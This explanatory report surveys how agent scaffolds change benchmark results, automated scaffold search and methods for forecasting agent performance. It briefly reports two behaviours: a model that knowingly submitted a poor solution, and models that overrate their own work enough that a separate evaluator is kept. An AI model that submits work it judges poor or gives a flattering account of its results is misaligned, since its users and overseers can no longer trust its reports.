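A limit on the length of a single response may matter more, and may explain why OpenCode trailed in Liu and Han's tests of the model Qwen3.8-27B. In those tests, 34 OpenCode runs ended when a response hit this limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the 73 affected tasks and ran each one twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That fits the explanation, though the difference could still be chance (p = 0.076). They ruled out time limits on the main task set, because no OpenCode run there reached the time limit.

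**Handling of errors.** Li and colleagues compared transcripts of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. The model started 180 of the 192 responses to failures that they coded, so the most important factor was usually whether the scaffold had reported the failure in a form the model could use. Kimi K3 often requested a file edit without supplying the new text. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions, and it stopped 48 Kimi runs for this reason. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

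Pi's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run. In one image-editing task, Kimi started a program that waited forever for input. In Pi, Kimi received no further signal and failed at the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and Kimi diagnosed the problem and passed. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its commands in Pi, which may be why it did well there.

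These habits could plausibly explain the interactions, but Li and colleagues did not isolate any component. Doing so would require, for example, adding a time limit to Pi and changing nothing else. Provider connection errors also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the scaffold's lack of resilience, not to the model.

A written plan can help a model organise a long task, but it can also make the model stick with a bad approach. METR describes a single run in which Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to undo steps it has already ticked off.

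Starace's results are consistent with anchoring. Haiku, the weakest model, did worst in planner-then-executor, where the executor is prompted to follow the plan and there is no step for revising it. Haiku scored more than twice as high on Level 2 in Planner-Actor-Rater, which allows the plan to be revised. But Haiku may instead be poor at following instructions from a fresh prompt, or may benefit from having its answers checked. A direct test would give Haiku a plan written by Opus, and Opus a plan written by Haiku. Starace left out these combinations to avoid confusing the effect of the scaffold with the effect of mixing models.

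## Whether better models need less scaffolding

Scaffold effects would be easier to forecast if they followed a trend, and many people who build agents expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that scaffolds contain assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and warns that these become outdated as models improve. On this view, a scaffold patches weaknesses that later training removes, and the easiest fix is often to wait. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), recalls that improving a coding scaffold used to feel silly, because a new model would arrive at the same price or less and "paper over" most of the problems.

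Others expect scaffolds to remain useful, partly because a stronger model can do more with the same tools. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani rejects the advice to wait for the next model and argues that a better scaffold can let a model draw on abilities that the current scaffold leaves unused.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit for comparing a better scaffold with a bigger model. Let $p(C)$ be the score of a model trained with computation $C$, and $p^*(C)$ the score of the same model with some improvement added after training, such as a scaffold. Find the computation $C'$ at which a model without the improvement would score equally well:

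$$p(C') = p^*(C), \qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the improvement is worth as much, on that benchmark, as five times the training computation.

Davidson and colleagues' main example of a scaffold is LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions and uses test results and the model's own judgements to decide where to look next. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt on the HumanEval programming problems. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training computation. This figure leaves out the computation used to answer each problem, which was about 80 times as much with LATS. They gave no estimate for many other scaffolds, because a bare language model can't play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment and so has no score to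 compare.

If training gradually makes scaffolds unnecessary, $C'/C$ should fall towards 1 as $C$ grows. If stronger models make better use of scaffolds, the ratio should hold steady or rise. Davidson and colleagues did not settle which happens. In the experiments they reviewed, chain-of-thought prompts usually helped larger models more than smaller ones, but they estimated smaller gains for newer models on other data sets.

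Forum writers of the period disagreed about whether scaffolds added much. One knew of no task, apart from contrived ones, on which a scaffold beat good prompting. Another pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code for each new skill and saving it for reuse. Voyager got worse when its makers removed parts of the scaffold. The sceptic accepted the example but thought a large laboratory would get the same result mostly by training, with a much simpler scaffold. In a later discussion, a writer with views similar to the sceptic's allowed that scaffolds might matter more once AI systems wrote large numbers of them on their own.

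### The spread across model generations

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified for models from several generations. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which replaces the agent loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Their range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 runs from 73.2% for Opus 4 to 77.6% for Opus 4.5. Because this 4.4-point range mixes two models, it doesn't show that the 15.6-point gap between scaffolds has shrunk. The next table separates the models and leaves out the developers' own scaffolds. Its last column gives the share of the worse scaffold's failures that the better scaffold avoided.

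| Model | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Difference (points) | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 38.8 | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 53.6 | 4.6 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 0.8 | 3% |

The row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet omits a score of 33.6% from June 2024, which predates the October version of the model that Guo and colleagues list for the other entries.

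From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the difference in points shrinks with each model, largely because better models have fewer failures left to fix. A scaffold that fixes one failure in five adds 15 points for a model that solves 25% of the tasks and 4 points for one that solves 80%. The share of failures avoided stayed near a fifth until Opus 4.5, when it fell to 3%. However, the table omits the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, and counting that score raises the share to 18%.

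The scaffolds also differ from row to row. Nobody reports a score for Opus 4.5 with the 2024 version of SWE-agent that gave GPT-4o its lowest score, so a narrower spread could mean that designers had abandoned weaker scaffolds. Guo and colleagues add that reasoning settings and retry limits sometimes differed.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaves more room for improvement, and its leaderboard shows no trend toward smaller gaps between scaffolds. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 15.7 points. For three later models the ranges were 13.7 points (GPT-5.3-Codex), 18.4 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 20.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Opus 4.6, Osmani's example, scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in the best scaffold. These are public submissions, and some of their makers tuned the scaffold to this benchmark, so the ranges are better evidence of what tuning can add than of the difference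 between two ordinary products. Starace's GAIA experiment, which held the scaffolds fixed, also found no steady decline in the gap, since the strongest Claude model had the largest gap on the harder questions.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in September 2026, scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

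The scaffolds differ in what the model can see of its own earlier work. In ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, the model chooses what to write in visible notes, and the scaffold carries these notes forward. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features that OpenAI built for managing its models' context. It preserves the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them appear here, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

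| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra cost less and scored at least 96.7% at every setting when its earlier reasoning was available. Its score otherwise depended heavily on the setting.

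*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already explained the likely cause. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

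These results count against the idea that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve. The stronger model gained more points (36 at maximum effort, compared with 25 for Sol), although the two comparisons used different sets of games. But the results don't show that strong models need elaborate scaffolds. OpenAI's models had learned to rely on retained reasoning because they were trained with it, and the Standard scaffold removed it.

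The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different scaffolds, but its headline overstates the scaffold's effect. In the Standard scaffold alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so the change of model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. An agent that builds its own tools during a run needs fewer from its developer, but it still needs a scaffold that lets it run them.

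### Parts that Anthropic removed

Anthropic has described several cases in which it removed parts of a scaffold after a model upgrade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic made the scaffold restart the model with a fresh context. Opus 4.5 had this problem less, according to a March 2026 post by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, which the blogger daniel-guooo summarised in *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*. Anthropic could therefore run a long software build as one session with ordinary compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped having the scaffold divide the build into "sprints". According to Harness Guide, another summary of the post, Anthropic still found a separate evaluator worth keeping because the model overrates its own work.

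Later in 2026, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic telling an interviewer that the new models do better with fewer instructions and that examples tend to constrain them.

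Small evaluations often miss real differences, so the strength of "no measurable loss" as evidence depends on how large the evaluations were. Showing that better models made the text unnecessary would also require giving an older model the same shortened prompt and finding that it does worse. Otherwise, the deleted instructions might never have helped. The cut left Claude Code's tools, permissions and compaction in place, so it is evidence about instructions more than about scaffolds in general.

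Prices can also make scaffolds more valuable as models improve. Breunig thinks that Fable ended the period when waiting made sense. Fable was excellent but very expensive, and cheaper models were good enough for much of the work, so developers began to plan which model should do what, a job for the scaffold.

### Searching for scaffolds automatically

Some researchers have models write and improve scaffolds while the weights stay frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known example. The name refers to a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a benchmark test. It starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and repeats four steps:

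1. Software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent's model reads logs of the parent's own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into the agent's code.
3. Software tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it still works, and on another 140 if it is among the best so far.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

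After 80 rounds on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. The new features included the ability to view selected lines of a file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, which is why the archive keeps such agents. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive or had the original agent make every change.

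The gain looks large because the starting agent was deliberately simple. According to Guo and colleagues, hand-built scaffolds had already brought the same model to between 49% and 54%, so the search, which took about two weeks, roughly matched human designers.

Later systems extend the loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, part of which was fixed in the original. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones. Its best scaffold for Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 74.7% for a strong hand-engineered scaffold.

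### Whether found scaffolds work with other models

A scaffold that only compensates for one model's habits should do little to help another model. Researchers have tested this by freezing a scaffold found with one model and running other models in it. The table below gives results from Zhang and colleagues, *StarHarness* (2026), *HarnessTTT* (2026), *AutoSaddler* (2026), *HarnessCompass* (2026), *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) and *Bad Genius* (2026).

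| Source | Model used in the search | Model tested afterwards | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +40.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | +10.0 |
| *StarHarness* (ITBench) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | +46.3 |
| *StarHarness* (ITBench) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | +27.9 |
| *HarnessTTT* | Qwen3.5-9B | Five larger models | +1.2 to +13.4 |
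| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +5.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 |
| *Pistis Technical Report* | Pistis-27B-Agentic | GPT-5.5 | +4.0 |
| *Bad Genius* | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 | 0.0 |

Most scaffolds found for one model help other models at least a little. The gains can't be compared between studies because each is measured from a different starting scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, gained 40 points from a start of only 19.0%, but the same model solves 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines. *Bad Genius* is a harder test because it changed the benchmark along with the model.

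*VERSE* (2026) suggests why some scaffolds transfer and others don't. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, carried over to new models, while parts tuned to one small model's quirks did not. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) found that a fixed scaffold could significantly improve results for some combinations of model and problem and worsen them for others.

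*StarHarness* allows the cleanest comparison of weaker and stronger models, because it ran one frozen scaffold with three GPT-5 series models on three enterprise benchmarks. The gain from the scaffold was smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4-mini on all three: 27.9 points against 46.3, 10.7 against 17.5, and 25.3 against 40.4. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because on ITBench the scaffold multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 for GPT-5.5 and by 7.8 for GPT-5.4-mini. This supports the view that scaffolds make up for models' weaknesses, though GPT-5.5, the strongest model, still gained at least 10 points on every benchmark.

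### Whether a found scaffold can replace a better model

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, compared small models in scaffolds found by the *Meta-Harness* method with stronger models in the original scaffolds. They ran every task up to 64 or 128 times to distinguish scaffolds that make a model more reliable from scaffolds that let it solve new tasks. On LawBench, which involved predicting the charges in legal cases, GPT-OSS-20B in its new scaffold beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on a single attempt. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts the small model had solved 56% of the cases at least once and the large one 60%.

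Most of the small model's improvement came from cases it could already solve some of the time. With the original scaffold, it had solved 53 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new scaffold, it solved 49 of these and 7 others. The compute-equivalent gain of a scaffold therefore depends on the number of attempts. The new scaffold helped more than switching from the small model to the large one at a single attempt, but less at 64.

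A scaffold can let an agent solve new tasks by changing what the agent finds. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, including one about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold had Qwen3-8B repeat the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts the agent never reached the article on the producer, George Litto. The new scaffold searched for the name the model had just learned. The agent then reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model could evidently find the answer once it had the article, so this result doesn't refute the claim that scaffolds can't supply a missing capability.

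The new scaffolds barely increased the share of hard HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B could solve. After 128 attempts, it had solved 71% to 73% of them at least once, compared with 71% in the original scaffold and 78% for the larger Qwen3-32B. The percentages fit a set of 41 hard questions, which would make the gap to the larger model two or three questions. But Kim and colleagues also checked all 40 scaffolds from one search, and the small model solved fewer of the hard questions than the larger one in every scaffold. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, increasing the same model's reasoning effort matched the best new scaffold. With medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 83% of the hard tasks at least once in the original scaffold and 89% to 92% in the new ones. With high effort, it solved 92% in the original scaffold.

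## Forecasting agent performance from measurements of the model

If better scaffolds can't close the gap between a small model and a larger one on hard questions, measurements of a model should carry some information about any agent built on it. Forecasters predict an agent's performance from its model in several steps, each of which adds error. They use training computation to predict loss, and loss to predict scores on ordinary tests. They then combine many such scores into one number for general capability, which they use to predict performance on agent tasks.

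### From training computation to test scores

The link between computation and loss is the tightest. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a version of the scaling law for loss that separates a model's size $N$ from the amount of text $D$ it trained on:

$$\hat L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ corresponds to $L_\infty$ in the simpler formula, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Developers often train a small model on more text than is optimal under this formula, because small models are cheaper to run. The raw amount of computation then overstates the model's quality. To correct for this, Pimpale and colleagues calculate the loss that the formula gives for the model's actual $N$ and $D$, and then the smallest amount of computation that could have reached the same loss.

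The formula covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Most leading developers also no longer publish how much computation they used, so forecasters often can't apply the most reliable link to the models they care about most.

The next step, predicting test scores, is less reliable. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Owen that computation predicts a model's average score over many tasks but not its score on a single task. In a test on 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. When they used corrected computation as the input, the typical error was about 10 points out of 100.

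### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks (its notes on the method give the number as 15). The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This is roughly what one would expect if a single general capability factor explained most of the differences between models.

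Epoch AI warns that progress over time inflates such correlations. Suppose twelve models come out in four yearly batches of three, and every model beats all models from earlier batches on two benchmarks. Within each batch, the models rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. The rank correlation over all twelve models is 0.89, but anyone who used one benchmark to rank the latest batch would get its order on the other backwards. In Epoch AI's data, METR's time horizons span models from 2019 to 2025, so they correlate with almost any other benchmark that covers a similar period.

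Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the pattern into a formula. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4o (estimated capability 1.77) should score 33% and GPT-5 (2.65) should score 88%.

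Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can therefore share a scale even if nobody ran them on the same benchmark. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method to continuously updated data, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores.

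On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Its S shape is a convention, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted just as well. The two shapes can give different forecasts for models stronger than any in the data.

Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern of specialisation that one number can't represent. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

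Computation alone is also a poor starting point for a forecast, because capability depends on training methods too. Ho and colleagues model a system's position on the capability scale as $C = k \ln F + b$, where $F$ is training computation and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the computation added between 0.28 and 0.46 units. With computation held constant, better methods added about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Ignoring a single year of better methods can therefore make a forecast nearly as inaccurate as a tenfold error in computation.

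The index measures more than the bare model, because it includes agent results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, points out that the index takes each model's best score across evaluation settings and that one of its five benchmark groups is for agents. Ho and colleagues left out the many scaffolds that developers had tuned for SWE-bench Verified, partly because tuning for one benchmark would distort the estimate of a model's general capability. But their 38 benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer's desktop. Part of the index's success at predicting agent performance therefore comes from earlier agent results.

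Shi and colleagues found that complete agents also fit a single scale fairly well across 54 benchmarks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of computer-science research tasks, adapts Epoch AI's method to agents by estimating one strength for each agent from its individual runs. This method treats the model and scaffold as one unit, so the estimate can't forecast how the same model would perform in a new scaffold.

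### From the capability factor to time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested the link to agents with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for a random 60% of the models METR had measured, and used the other 40% to check it. The $R^2$ was 0.85, and the result was

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula's values roughly match METR's if $h$ is in minutes. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 181 for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5, 60 and 214 minutes, so the formula is off by a factor of up to 1.6 for these three models.

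A line like this is plausible because METR's estimates use nearly the same curve. METR models an agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ as $\sigma(\beta(\ln h - \ln t))$, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. If difficulty rises steadily with that logarithm, $C$ and $\ln h$ measure much the same thing on two scales.

Combining many benchmarks improves the predictions. Scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.75. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to be tested individually, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and it is a reason not to treat one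 agent benchmark as a stand-in for another.

The $R^2$ of 0.85 is less impressive for comparing current models, because progress over time raises it too. If the models' time horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of 8, an $R^2$ of 0.85 leaves a typical error of a factor of 2.2. Models released within a few months of each other might have horizons that differ from their average by only a factor of 2, and a forecast with a 2.2-fold error would be useless for telling them apart.

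The predicted time horizon grows exponentially with capability, $C$. One unit of $C$ multiplies the horizon by 40, so small errors in $C$ produce large errors in the prediction. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were all within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1 in time horizon. Estimated capability was also 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report publicly than on benchmarks they don't. That difference could be due to chance, but it would change a predicted horizon by a factor of 1.6.

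### Why small differences grow in long tasks

One possible explanation for such a steep relationship is that small errors compound over a run. If a single mistake ruins a task and a model gets each step right independently with probability $p$, it finishes a 200-step task with probability $p^{200}$. A model that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 13% of the time, and one that is 99.5% reliable succeeds 37% of the time.

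A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, because both would score close to 100%. An evaluator would need to grade about 4,700 steps from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On 200-step tasks, one model would succeed almost three times as often as the other.

The number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

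This comes to 69 steps at 99% reliability and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. If each additional unit of capability divides the error rate by the same factor, the time horizon grows exponentially with capability, as in Ho and colleagues' formula.

Real agents violate both assumptions. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, its chance of success on a 200-step task is $(1 - 0.01(1-r))^{200}$. Repairing half of the errors raises this chance from 13% to 37%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 82%.

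How often an agent recovers from a failure depends partly on whether its scaffold reports the failure, as with the stalled command in Li and colleagues' transcripts. A forecast of the agent's performance therefore has to account for how the scaffold reports failures, even when the model's error rate per step is known exactly.

Mistakes also cluster on certain tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now finishes 51% of the tasks. The average error rate can't distinguish this model from one that finishes 13%.

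### Forecasts with a simple and a specialised scaffold

Pimpale and colleagues asked whether it is better to forecast a score directly or to forecast general capability first and derive the score from that. They compared two predictors, a model's release date and its training computation, and two measures of capability.

One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. As in chess, a model's rating rises when it wins. The other measure was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Ruan and colleagues had earlier found that it explains about 80% of that variation.

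Pimpale and colleagues tested each method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones that set records at the time. The table gives the typical errors in points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Starting point | Score forecast directly | Through the Elo rating | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

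Forecasting capability first usually helped, but going from computation to Elo gave the worst result. Few models set records in any period, so the measured errors are rough estimates. None of the six benchmarks involves an agent, so the test supports the method only for ordinary question answering.

To forecast agent performance, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because both are public for nearly every leading model. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of security challenges, using their own simple scaffold. The scaffold had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and it ended each run after 50 messages or two million tokens.

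Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold. The paper lists 62.2% as the best known public result with the same model, in a scaffold built for the benchmark. The 29-point gap is about three times the typical error of the paper's forecasting method.

They therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast also included the best public scores. For January 2026, the first predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the second 87%. The first predicted that agents would reach 90% in January 2028, and the second in March 2026. On Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 were closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

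Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored between 76.8% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in the results Guo and colleagues collected. The high-elicitation forecast was 6 to 10 points too high, and the low-elicitation forecast was more than 20 points too low. The comparison isn't exact, because none of these scores come from the simple scaffold with its 50-message limit. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method might underestimate progress because it didn't account for models that learn to reason at length before answering.

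### Forecasting ranks instead of scores

When the scaffold changes, forecasts of how agents rank may hold up better than forecasts of their scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used data from eight benchmarks to test whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks predict its result on all of them. When the data used to fit the prediction could include other agents with the same scaffold, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.95 and the $R^2$ for scores was 0.90. For agents whose scaffold did not appear in the fitting data, the rank correlation was 0.92, but the $R^2$ fell to 0.65.

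These figures come from the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods Ndzomga tried, the results for unfamiliar scaffolds were 0.87 and 0.50.

Ndzomga's most reliable rule was to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, because very easy and very hard tasks do little to show which agent is better. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which matters when a single run of an agent on one benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars.

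The study is limited evidence about scaffolds, for two reasons. The $R^2$ dropped even further, to 0.54, when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents, so an unfamiliar scaffold isn't the only thing that makes score forecasts worse. More importantly, every agent had already attempted the selected tasks in its own scaffold. The study shows that an agent's scores on part of a benchmark predict its scores on the rest, but it doesn't test whether a model keeps its rank when it moves to a different scaffold.

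Hardy and colleagues tested that more directly, with a coefficient that is high when the same models rank similarly in different scaffolds on the same tasks. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.004 to 0.58. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's method had a rank correlation of 0.91 for unfamiliar scaffolds. Both studies used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so their results differ mainly because they tested different things. A forecaster can rank agents well after a partial run in the new scaffold, but without that run, a model's rank in the old scaffold may say almost nothing about its rank in the new one.

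### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR published them. Respondents to a social media poll had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

1. The forecaster started from Epoch AI's data and added scores from four recent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.
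2. A fit of the logistic formula to ten agent and reasoning benchmarks then gave a capability estimate for each model.
3. A regression on eight models that METR had already measured, with more weight on the stronger ones, converted capability into a time horizon.

The fit's estimate for Codex was close to the poll, but its estimate for Opus was far above it. The two models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63% in the same scaffold. The high estimate for Opus came mostly from its high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the fit. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the scores that made their models look good, and instead guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

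Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding these scores to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Codex, which had a SWE-Bench Pro score, moved slightly ahead of Opus, which had none. Gemini ranked first, at 11 hours.

Solving the logistic formula for capability shows how another company's model could change the estimate for Opus:

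$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$. If this were its only score and the benchmark's estimated difficulty fell by 0.3 units, the model's estimated capability would also fall by 0.3 units. Ho and colleagues' conversion would then cut its predicted time horizon to a third, even though the model and its score hadn't changed. Other scores reduce this effect, but Opus had only four in this fit.

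METR announced its own estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on 20 February. The estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a mistake in the organisation's statistical model. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus fell to about 12 hours. METR's figure for Codex was about 5.8 hours.

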